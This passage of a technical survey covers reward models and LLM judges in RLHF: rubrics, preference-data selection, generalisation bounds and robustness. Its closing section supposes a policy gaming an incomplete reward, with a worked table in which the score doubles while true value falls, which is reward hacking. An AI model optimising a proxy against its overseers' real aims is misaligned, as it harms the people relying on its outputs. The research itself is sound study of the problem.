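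But a rubric can do more than remind a judge to state its standards. Rubrics that a judge writes for itself also provide that reminder, yet *C2* (2026) found that they lowered the accuracy of a reward model that reasons before choosing. To address this, it trained the model on both helpful and misleading rubrics. The resulting Qwen3-8B model averaged 78.5%, matching an ordinary reasoning reward model given rubrics written by Qwen3-32B. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also starts from a gap between rubrics that models write for themselves and those that people write. It uses HelpSteer3 comparisons to fit and prune a bank of criteria over three rounds.

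### Testing preferences that the judge cannot guess

Testing on unusual preferences would help separate what the judge contributes from what the comparisons contribute. Suppose an organisation's editors prefer answers that give the risks before the recommendation, even when this makes the answer less direct. If a judge without a rubric matches their choices only half the time, and a rubric learned from 70 of those choices raises its accuracy on new prompts to 80%, the rubric must have given the judge information it lacked.

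Testing with reversed preferences is simpler, but as with ICAI's constitutions, a judge could pass by learning only to pick the opposite of its usual choice. Arbitrary preferences that no single rule connects to ordinary ones would be harder to guess.

Researchers could also shuffle the labels of the 70 original pairs and learn another rubric from them. If this rubric raised accuracy on ordinary benchmarks as much as the original did, the recorded choices would have contributed very little to the gain. Auto-Rubric's experiments used ordinary preferences with their original labels, so they don't rule this out.

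Such a test would be fair only if the judge followed criteria it would not have produced itself. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. They had another language model rewrite the criteria for 1,000 conversations to require the opposite, and left the responses unchanged. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B should then have reversed its verdicts, but it did so for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

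Bagaria and colleagues also found that a classifier could predict the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses. The reversal experiment is stronger evidence, although it used one small judge, and some of the rewritten criteria may have been faulty.

Other judges do respond to changes in a policy's requirements. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved safety rules from strict to lenient and found that at least 99% of the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe. Yet the judges also changed verdicts when a policy was reworded without changing its meaning. A more lenient rule is much easier to accept than a reversed one, so these results are little evidence of whether a judge would apply a standard that contradicts its own.

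### The same rubric with another judge

Verdicts reached with a rubric depend partly on the size of the judge model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave judges of several sizes the same criteria and measured how often their verdicts matched GPT-4o's. Weighted agreement rose from 37.0% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 88.8% for one with 8 billion.

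The smallest model may have had the relevant information despite its low score. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal activations, agreement rose to 80.2%. The classifier learned from GPT-4o's labels, so it may also have picked up GPT-4o's interpretation of the criteria.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes three effects of replacing the judge: a general rise or fall in scores, changes in the order of responses, and a loss of the ability to tell responses apart. A developer can correct a general shift by recalibrating, but changes in order require scoring the responses again. The paper advises testing every new judge on a fixed set of examples first, and not using its scores at all if it can no longer tell responses apart.

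Even the numbers attached to a rubric's levels can affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels, kept their descriptions, and converted the scores back to the original scale. A judge that followed only the descriptions would have given the same scores as before, apart from random variation. The reversal affected every tested judge to some degree.

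### A new rubric for every pair

Auto-Rubric applies one rubric to every prompt. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to write a new rubric for each pair of responses. For 3,000 comparisons, a teacher model with 235 billion parameters analysed both responses, quoted evidence for its claims and wrote a short rubric that explained the recorded choice. The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge that followed it picked the preferred response. They then trained Qwen3-8B to write similar rubrics.

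For each new pair, the trained model writes a rubric from the prompt and both responses, without knowing which response people preferred. A separate Qwen3-8B judge then uses the rubric and needs no training of its own. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 85.8%, compared with 76.4% without a rubric and 79.0% when the training rubrics came directly from the teacher, without the detailed comparison. Training the rubric model on 1,000 examples instead of 3,000 gave nearly the same accuracy, 85.6%, and training it on 12,000 raised accuracy only to 86.0%.

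On RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues report 74.7% for Qwen3-8B without a rubric and 86.1% with one, but this 11-point gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. Auto-Rubric reports 86.9% for the same model on the same benchmark without any rubric, perhaps because the model was allowed to reason before answering. Testing the rubric against this stronger baseline would show how much of the gain remains.

Writing the rubric after seeing both responses also makes it hard to separate setting a standard from choosing a winner. In one example, a user asked for an executive summary of a company. One response was a concise paragraph, and the other was a long report that broke off mid-sentence. The generated rubric required a complete summary and prohibited unrequested headings and bullet points. Both rules are reasonable, but they match the second response's faults exactly, so the rubric writer may have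 decided which response was better and then written rules to fit.

This method also loses some of the readability that made rubrics attractive. People can read each rubric, but the standards for producing rubrics are in a neural network's weights, so people can't review them all in advance as they can with Auto-Rubric's five headings.

### Scoring responses separately or comparing them

A judge can score each response against the criteria and compare the totals, or decide which response is better on each criterion. The choice matters when both responses are acceptable. Suppose two web pages have readable text, working buttons and the requested colours. Both pass all three checks, so their totals tie, even though one may be far more pleasant to use. Comparing the pages directly would reveal the difference.

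Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, tested both approaches on BigCodeReward, in which people compared programs, web pages and games written by language models. The judge had to predict whether people preferred the first response, the second, or considered them tied. Without explicit criteria, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right 60.4% of the time. The best of five existing methods that scored responses separately reached 55.0%. When the judge compared the responses on each criterion, accuracy was 61.8%.

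The full method scored 66.3%. It splits criteria that produce ties into finer ones and discards verdicts that change when the order of the responses is reversed. It also gives the judge written guidance about how its preferences tend to differ from people's. A language model produced this guidance by comparing the judge's verdicts and explanations with people's choices on roughly 950 comparisons, about 20% of the dataset. People had not explained their choices in full, so another model inferred their likely reasons.

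Adding this guidance to the original judge, without explicit criteria, raised accuracy to 64.4% and gave two thirds of the full method's improvement. The guidance records what the judge tends to get wrong and omits standards it already follows. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote the guidance itself, the full method still reached 65.2%, compared with 66.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it, so the gain didn't depend on a stronger model supplying its own preferences.

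Xie and colleagues point out that separate scoring is practical because it gives each response a reward that developers can use directly in reinforcement learning and shows which criteria the response failed to meet. Training may overcome some of the weaknesses of separate scoring. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a judge on ordinary pairwise comparisons but has it score the two responses separately, and rewards it when the preferred response scores higher. The method alternates this with training a rubric writer, which it rewards when the criteria help the judge rank the responses correctly.

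More recent results support scoring responses separately, at least with trained models. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces ReVeR, which writes its criteria from the task without seeing the responses, so it cannot tailor them to a preferred response. A judge with tools then checks each response separately. ReVeR was more accurate on average than rubric reward models that compare pairs, most clearly on following instructions. The CriterAlign results are compatible with this, since they came from judges without such training and from coding tasks where people's choices often depended on appearance and ease of use.

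Liu and Wang trained the rubric writer further with reinforcement learning. Its rubrics then predicted people's preferences better but became less faithful as rubrics. Higher preference accuracy also did not always lead to better policies. A developer who selects rubrics only by how well they predict choices may therefore get criteria that are less suitable for people to read or for training a policy.

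## Keeping a small subset of the comparisons

A developer can also condense preference data by keeping some comparisons and dropping the rest. Auto-Rubric turned its 70 pairs into text, but selection leaves the kept records unchanged, including any annotator identities or reasons. Three studies from 2025 report that training on a well-chosen 10% of a dataset produces a better policy than training on all of it, but the results for reward models are less favourable.

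### Measuring a dataset before cutting it

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) proposed measuring preference datasets by scale, label noise and information content. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets.

Training on more comparisons improved accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but on RewardBench it often made no difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, outperformed models trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, so the relevance of the comparisons can matter more than their number.

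To study noise, they swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best held-out accuracy. Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, which is too strong, since one model lost about a fifth of its accuracy. Still, simple arithmetic explains why reward models tolerate random errors. If people choose A over B 90% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels leaves A with

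0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

A still wins most comparisons, so a reward model with enough data still ranks it first, but with a smaller score gap. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the noise increased. Errors that all favour one kind of response, such as long answers, would not cancel out.

The team measured information content by how similar the two responses in each pair were. Training on the less similar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

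Later work has extended such comparisons to datasets for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes how these datasets overlap. One, TuluDPO, combines 272,898 pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback. Another, ORPO, contains only pairs whose preferred response passed a minimum reward. The pairs in a "full dataset" may therefore already have been selected.

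### Three selection rules

The simplest rule uses the reward margin, which an existing reward model calculates for each pair:

margin = r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)

A large positive margin means that the reward model clearly agrees with the recorded choice. A negative margin means that it prefers the loser.

The implicit reward gap replaces the reward model with a policy that has already gone through DPO. The implicit reward of a response measures how much more likely training made it:

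r(x,y) = β · log(trained policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y)

The gap is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. If training made the winner four times as likely and the loser half as likely, the gap is β log 8, or about 0.21 when β is 0.1.

Preference variance describes a prompt rather than a pair. A developer has a model write several responses to the prompt, scores them with a reward model, and converts the score differences into predicted win probabilities p. Then

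preference variance = average of (p − ½)² over all pairs of responses

Three responses with scores of 2, 0 and −2 have a variance of about 0.17, while scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 give about 0.005. This calculation needs no human choices, so a developer could use it to decide which prompts to send to annotators. Calculating margins and gaps requires a recorded winner, so they can reduce training time but not the cost of labels.

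Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep pairs with large margins and large implicit gaps. They turn each measure into a probability that the label is right and combine the two probabilities:

p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 combine to only 0.69, so a low probability from one source is enough to move a pair well down the list.

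*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps instead, because pairs that a model already separates easily contribute little to DPO training. It ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first takes those with the most negative gaps, where the selecting model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one.

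Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts with the highest preference variance. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance of the policy's own implicit preferences. However, the proof treats the winner and loser as random draws from the policy. At the start of DPO, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every implicit reward is zero, the variance is zero, and the bound would rule out any update. Training on labelled pairs does change the policy, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for keeping high-variance prompts.

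### Policies trained on a tenth of the data

Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs, about 10%, from each of two versions of UltraFeedback and used them to train two versions of Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, their win rates were 3.6 to 4.0 percentage points higher than with the full dataset, or 1.4 to 4.1 points higher after correcting for length.

A smaller experiment tested subsets of 2,000 pairs each, taken from different parts of the range. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses to a reference.

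| Training data | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
| Random subset | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Margins and gaps combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |

The combined rule was the only one that did well on all three datasets. Pairs with the most negative gaps were much worse than random pairs.

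Yet Qi and colleagues succeeded with pairs from the low end of the same measure. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10% of each of four datasets, seven of eight win rates were higher than with the full dataset. The conflict may be explained by the different models used to select pairs. Deng and colleagues used a small model tuned on 2,000 pairs from the complete dataset, so a strongly negative gap suggested that a pair contradicted the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a larger model already trained on other preference data, so a negative gap could also reflect a difference between the datasets.

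A random 10% of the data also beat the full dataset on four of the eight win rates in the same experiment, which makes this success less impressive. Training on the full dataset involves about ten times as many updates, which may have moved the policy too far, and any small subset would avoid that.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance. The resulting policy won 37.0% of its AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons, while the policy trained on the full dataset won 36.4%, or 36.5% at its best checkpoint. They call this a significant improvement, but they report a typical standard error of one to two points, so the difference could easily be chance. They also call the labels human, although the labels came from GPT-4.

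The tests with half of the prompts are more convincing. Across two models, two datasets and three measures, the high-variance half beat a random half 11 times and tied once. A reward model chose the winner and loser in these tests, so the high-variance prompts also had clearer labels.

### Reward models gain less

Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the same kind of subsets. The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

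| Dataset | Selected 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 70.5 | 68.0 | 71.1 |

The full dataset gave the most accurate reward model in four of five cases, but the selected subsets came close and beat random subsets every time.

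Some categories had large changes that are not visible in overall accuracy. On Skywork, selection raised accuracy on hard chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9% but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. A random subset scored 63.4% on reasoning, so the loss came mostly from having less data, and the selection rule did not reduce it. Reasoning accuracy also fell on the three other datasets for which the team reported results by category.

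Qi and colleagues suggest that their rule suits DPO better because it measures difficulty in DPO's own terms. The tests also differ, since a policy can do well on AlpacaEval 2.0 by answering general requests well, while RewardBench has a separate category for reasoning.

Computing time also fell by less than the amount of data, because two models had to process every pair to calculate the gaps. Selecting pairs and training a policy on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset. The 83 minutes don't include the time to train those two models.

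### Is less data better, or are there fewer bad labels?

Deng and colleagues attribute their gains to removing bad labels, and on this account the small size of the subset is incidental. In their model, random labelling errors shrink the learned rewards towards zero, and choosing pairs with large margins pushes the rewards back up. The poor results from pairs with negative gaps support this explanation.

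Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, also aim to remove unreliable labels. They study data in which each label concerns one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and train a small reward model for each quality. For each pair, they calculate

preference divergence = −(sum of the predicted reward gaps for the other qualities)

Suppose a response won on honesty, and the other models give it leads of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2. The divergence is −0.9, so the other qualities mostly support the choice. Zhang and colleagues keep the pairs with the most negative values and report that 30% of the data worked better than the full set. They found conflicts between individual qualities and the overall preference in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. They assume that most such conflicts are errors, but some may be real trade-offs. A response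 saying the model can't do what the user asked may be more honest but less helpful, and dropping such pairs removes evidence of how people weigh honesty against helpfulness.

A margin rule can erase disagreement between people in the same way. Suppose 60 people choose A, 40 choose B, and the selecting model scores A one point higher. Each vote for A then has a margin of +1 and each vote for B −1. Deng and colleagues' method excludes negative margins, so it would drop all 40 votes for B, whether or not they were mistakes, and the pair would look unanimous.

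When Qi and colleagues varied the share of SHP data they kept, the reward model's accuracy was 71.1% with 15% of the data and 70.1% with all of it. Bad labels don't fully explain this result, because the pairs added last had the largest gaps and were the least likely to have wrong labels. The difference is only one point, but it suggests that some of the extra pairs were redundant for this test.

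A developer could separate the explanations by removing only the suspicious pairs and keeping the other 80% or 90% of the data. If this worked as well as the 10% subset with the same number of training updates, the developer would have no reason to think that less data is better in itself. Some of the subset's success may also come from what the models that selected it had already learned, as with Auto-Rubric's 70 pairs.

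### Writing new examples instead of selecting old ones

Dataset distillation creates a small set of synthetic examples to replace a large dataset. The goal is to find a set S of a fixed size that minimises

| expected loss after training on the full dataset − expected loss after training on S |

Researchers have developed this method mainly for images, using generative models or adjusting synthetic images until training on them has a similar effect to training on the full dataset. No established version appears to exist for preference data, where the method would have to generate a prompt, two responses and a choice between them. Datasets such as UltraFeedback contain synthetic labels, but nobody optimised their pairs to stand in for a larger dataset.

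In image classification, distillation has not clearly beaten selection. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (Mittal, Mehra and Kimball, 2026) compared seven distillation methods with four ways of selecting real images, using the same training procedures for both. On large datasets, the best distilled sets did about as well as selected subsets or worse, and some distilled sets failed to beat random subsets. Selected images also covered the original data better and took much less computation to prepare. These results may not carry over to text or preferences.

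### How selection loses rare prompts

Mittal and colleagues note that keeping only the hardest examples can fail badly when the subset is small, because such examples cover the data poorly and often have wrong labels. Qi and colleagues' reward model for SHP shows a similar drop, from 70.6% accuracy with the hardest 10% of pairs to 62.8% with the hardest 5%.

Preference data often lacks classes like those in image classification, where a developer can reserve places in the subset for every class. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, including 20 on medical prompts, and a developer keeps 50 at random. The subset will contain one medical comparison on average, and there is about a 35% chance that it will contain none.

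A rule that favours large margins may be worse. If the medical answers differ only in details such as a dose, the reward model may give them similar scores. If no medical pair has a margin above 2 and the 50 largest margins are all above 3, the subset will contain no medical pairs. A rule that favours small margins might keep all 20, including any with wrong labels, and medical prompts would then make up 40% of the subset instead of 2%.

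An overall test could easily miss the damage. If 2% of the test questions are medical and accuracy on them falls from 75% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only half a percentage point. Discarding comparisons can also remove the links that let a reward model compare responses indirectly.

The developer could instead randomly choose five of the medical pairs and 45 of the others. Giving each medical pair a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of about 22 would restore the original proportions. Five pairs are still little evidence about medical answers, and this method works only for topics the developer has thought to label.

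## How a condensed reward carries over to new prompts

A judgment about two responses to one prompt can help score a response to another prompt only if something connects the judgment to the new case. That connection can be features a neural network has learned, a written principle or rubric that a judge interprets, or a search for stored comparisons that resemble the new case.

### One preference, three routes

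Suppose annotators compared answers only to casual questions, such as how to keep basil alive, and always preferred the shorter one. A user then asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Most people would prefer a complete proof in 150 words to a 20-word response stating that the result is well known.

A network trained on these comparisons could learn "shorter is better" or "shorter is better for casual questions". Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the annotators' choices can't determine which one the network learns. The first rule favours B, while the second favours neither response. Learned features carry over to new prompts only if the network represents whatever drove people's choices and the comparisons vary enough to separate that from whatever merely accompanied it.

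A written principle can have the same flaw. A judge that follows "prefer the shorter response" literally will choose B. "Prefer shorter answers to casual questions" avoids the mistake but doesn't cover proofs, so the judge falls back on its own standards. It will probably choose A, but the annotators' choices won't have influenced that verdict. A written principle carries over to new prompts when its author states the right scope and the judge interprets it as the annotators would. It can then apply to prompts quite different from the original data. For example, PLUS profiles still predicted choices about unfamiliar animals, and Auto-Rubric's criteria from general conversations helped with maths.

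When a method consults the retained examples directly, for instance by putting them in a judge's prompt, the examples most similar to the new prompt determine which answer it prefers. For the request for a proof, the closest stored prompts might be "Is 51 a prime number?" and "What is 15% of 80?". The shorter answer won both times, so the examples favour B. These prompts resemble the new one in subject, but the choice should depend on whether the user needs to see the reasoning. The method therefore needs a measure of similarity that reflects what people care about. It also needs a similar example, which selection may have removed if the prompt was rare. If a developer instead trains a reward model on the retained examples, the model applies them to new prompts through the features it has learned.

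Real preference data often favours longer responses. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive responses, which tend to be longer. A reward model can then learn to favour length itself and overrate a rambling answer to a simple question.

### New prompts, new responses and new people

Held-out comparisons from the same dataset usually differ from the training data only in their prompts, since the same language models wrote the responses and the same group of people judged them. A reward model can do well on these comparisons and still fail when a policy writes in a style absent from the training data, or when a user has different tastes from the annotators.

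Results on new prompts can differ a lot. On PRISM, PLUS was slightly more accurate than a single reward for known users in new conversations but less accurate for new users. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did well on news articles, but both the articles and the summaries were new in that test.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests personal preferences separately and reports that its scores correlate much better with the quality of the resulting policies than other benchmarks' scores do. Some of this advantage is to be expected if the policies' responses were also judged by personal criteria, which general benchmarks don't measure.

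### Rewards that ignore the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that a reward model can reduce its training loss without using the prompt. Each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so recognising the better-looking response is often enough. They tested an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing the prompts in its training data with randomly chosen ones. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values. Both responses are usually off topic for a random prompt, so no particular gap is correct, but a model that relied heavily on the prompt should not have kept the original gaps.

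Mao and colleagues divide each score into two parts:

r(x,y) = prompt-related reward(x,y) + prompt-free reward(y)

For each pair of responses, they look for the prompt-free gap d that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(score gap for that prompt − d) = ½

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two responses. Once d is removed, the remaining reward favors neither response until a prompt is given.

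Suppose a reward model scores the same short and long responses under two equally weighted prompts, a casual question and a request for a full explanation. It scores the short response 3 points higher for the casual question and 1 point lower for the explanation. The prompt-free gap is the average, 1, which leaves prompt-related gaps of +2 and −2. If the model scored the short response 3 points higher for both prompts, the prompt-free gap would be 3 and both prompt-related gaps would be 0.

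During training, the method postpones pairs whose prompt-free gap already strongly favours the winner, though it can return to them later, and updates the model on the others. In one test, the researchers built a dataset from Reddit answers in which the longer response won 80% of the time. A one-billion-parameter model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 55.8% with the new method.

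In another test, the prompt was essential to judging which response was better. The researchers copied some of the pairs, added a request for the longest or shortest possible response, and swapped the winner and loser to match. Ordinary training on the enlarged dataset scored 46.4%, the new method scored 51.6%, and training on the original pairs alone scored 52.0%. The new method prevented most of the drop caused by the added pairs, but all three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

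With an 8-billion-parameter model and 300,000 comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82%. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificially constructed pairs, reached 77%. When reward models picked the best of 32 responses, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% with ordinary training to 44.7%.

A prompt-free preference can still be valid. People prefer coherent sentences to garbled ones whatever the question, and a method that treats every such preference as bias could weaken useful ones. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that their additive split may not suit every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score by itself.

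A response can also be relevant to the prompt without being good. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tested a "prompt decoder", which infers the prompt from a response. It could tell preferred responses from rewritten versions of them, but its accuracy in telling preferred from rejected responses stayed near 50%, however much data it had. This is plausibly because both responses in a pair usually address the prompt.

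Scores can also contain a part that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared reward models' average scores for each prompt with people's average ratings, using different responses for the two averages. On HelpSteer, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 between people's ratings of the two sets of responses. On Reddit posts, they were 0.00 to 0.09, compared with 0.54 for people. The useful differences between prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found earlier may therefore disappear on another kind of data.

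### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues studied when a reward learned from one set of comparisons will rank responses correctly in another, and found that it depends on the margin and the connectivity. The margin is the true score gap between the two responses in a test pair. If the true gap is 2 and the reward model's estimate of it is off by less than 2, the model still ranks the pair correctly, so larger margins leave more room for error.

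Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Take any two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, and calculate

(average squared difference between f's and g's score gaps in training) / (the same average in the test)

Connectivity, written λ, is the lowest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If two functions agree on every training comparison but disagree on the test data, λ is zero. For example, "shorter is better" and "shorter is better only for casual questions" are such a pair when the training data contains no proofs.

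For reward models that can represent the true reward, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

average squared error in the score gaps ≤ constant × C / λ

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · C / (k²λ)

The accuracy bound holds for any positive k. D is a constant, and C is larger for more flexible models and smaller when there are more comparisons.

Suppose a reward has one weight for length in casual answers and another for length in proofs. Proofs make up 1% of the training comparisons and half of the test comparisons, and the differences in length are similar in both sets. Two rewards that differ only in the weight for proofs give λ = 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If 95% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and D · C is 0.005, the bound guarantees 70% accuracy. Raising the share of proofs in training to 10%, with the same total number of comparisons,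 increases λ to 0.2 and the guarantee to 92.5%. If the training comparisons include no proofs, λ is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee.

With one prompt and a separate score for each response, λ depends on the network of comparisons. λ is zero if the responses split into two groups with no comparisons between them, because raising every score in one group by the same amount would not change the fit.

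Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data with 16 prompts and 16 responses. Spacing the true scores evenly enlarged the smallest margins without changing the ranking, and this improved accuracy most when data was scarce. They then varied how they chose the losing responses. Connectivity fell to less than 1/100 of its peak when the losers were nearly always poor responses, and to less than 1/600 when they were nearly always good ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and choosing losers to raise it helped only when the margins were already large enough.

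They also trained four linear rewards, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different real dataset, using frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback test, with labels from a Skywork reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
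| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused datasets had the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. UltraFeedback had higher accuracy than SHP despite its lower connectivity, which the researchers attribute to UltraFeedback's larger margins. But those are the margins the reward models learned, while the theorem concerns the true margins.

The connectivity estimates are also questionable. By the definition, comparisons from the same source as the test should have a connectivity of about 1, yet the estimate for UltraFeedback is 0.0009. The estimate depends on the worst-covered combination of thousands of features, so chance differences between samples could dominate it. The table also covers only four datasets, so it is at most a rough illustration of the theory.

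### Which comparisons to keep

The theory suggests keeping comparisons that rule out plausible rewards that would disagree with each other on future prompts. After a few hundred casual questions where the shorter answer won, thousands more add little, but a handful of comparisons where people preferred the longer answer could rule out "shorter is always better". A developer who expects many requests for proofs should therefore make proofs a larger share of the condensed dataset than they were of the original.

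Selecting pairs with large margins doesn't ensure that a reward carries over to new prompts, because all of those pairs might differ in the same way. Removing close pairs from the training data also doesn't make future pairs easier to rank. Before discarding data, a developer could calculate connectivity for a linear reward on frozen features. If it is low, a more flexible model that includes all those linear rewards can't have higher connectivity, because it adds more ways for two rewards to disagree.

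Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use a similar condition to bound the policy's generalisation error in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume a linear reward and data that covers the relevant features well enough. Their bound shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the bound. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't help if the coverage condition is still not met.

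### How the structure of a dataset affects generalisation

An earlier theory, from *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), treats preference data as a network of responses, linked by comparisons that people made and by similarities that the language model learned before it became a reward model. Suppose people compared A with B and C with D, and the model treats B and C as similar. The model can then estimate how A compares with D by following the path from A to B to C to D. Each step adds uncertainty, so a good dataset connects most pairs of responses by short, reliable paths.

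The researchers used this theory to study responses that branch from a shared opening. For varied tasks with limited data, they predict that branching reduces uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n / log log n compared with independently written responses, where n is the number of comparisons. Under other assumptions, independent responses do equally well or better.

The experiments covered conversation, dialogue summaries and school maths, with about 20,000 comparisons for each structure and task. Policies trained with the branching data won 74%, 58% and 63% of comparisons, respectively, against policies trained with independent responses. GPT-4 labelled the training data and judged the results. Its context included the shared opening when it labelled branching responses, so better labels may explain some of the gain. The theory covers only one prompt at a time, so it explains how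 a reward carries over to new responses but not to new prompts.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness in training?

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test reward models on unseen prompts, but developers mainly want to know which reward model will produce the best policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares benchmark scores with results from best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses, and from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The eight strongest "on-policy" reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. The lowest-scoring of them produced the best PPO policy, which averaged 60.7, while the policy from the highest-scoring one averaged 59.8.

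Across these eight models, the benchmark's correlation with the results was about 0.35 for best-of-N and −0.22 for PPO. Neither is distinguishable from zero with so few models. The PPO results also differed by only 1.2 points, which left little variation for any benchmark to predict. The benchmark could still be good at separating strong reward models from weak ones. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to consider the match between reward model and policy as well as the benchmark score.

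*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not reliably lead to better policies. Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. A model that scores three responses 0.02, 0.01 and 0 may rank them perfectly, but these scores give a policy much less direction than 2, 1 and 0 would.

A reward model can also reach the right verdict for a reason that won't carry over to new prompts. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation with each verdict. Their accuracy was only weakly correlated with the quality of the policies trained on them. A score that also measured whether the explanations were sound had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on HelpSteer3. In the earlier example, a judge that always picks the shorter response would be right about every casual question, but a developer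 who read its explanations would have some warning that it might reject the proof.

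## How a condensed reward holds up under training, bad labels and changing values

A reward can predict people's choices well and still fail when a policy trains against it. During training, the policy starts to write responses that the starting model rarely wrote. Whether these responses are good can then depend on a quality that hardly affected the original choices.

### How an omitted quality becomes important

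Suppose a response's true value is f₁ + 2f₂, where f₁ measures clarity and f₂ measures accuracy, but the summary keeps only f₁. Clarity and accuracy may rise and fall together in the starting model's responses. If three responses have (f₁, f₂) scores of (2,2), (4,4) and (5,5), ranking them by f₁ alone gives the right order, so a test on such responses would not reveal that the reward ignores accuracy.

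Now suppose the policy can put only limited effort into each response, so that f₁ + f₂ = 10, and training pushes it towards the highest reward.

| | f₁ | f₂ | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| After training | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The reward doubles while the true value falls by a third. Putting all the effort into accuracy would have raised the true value to 20.

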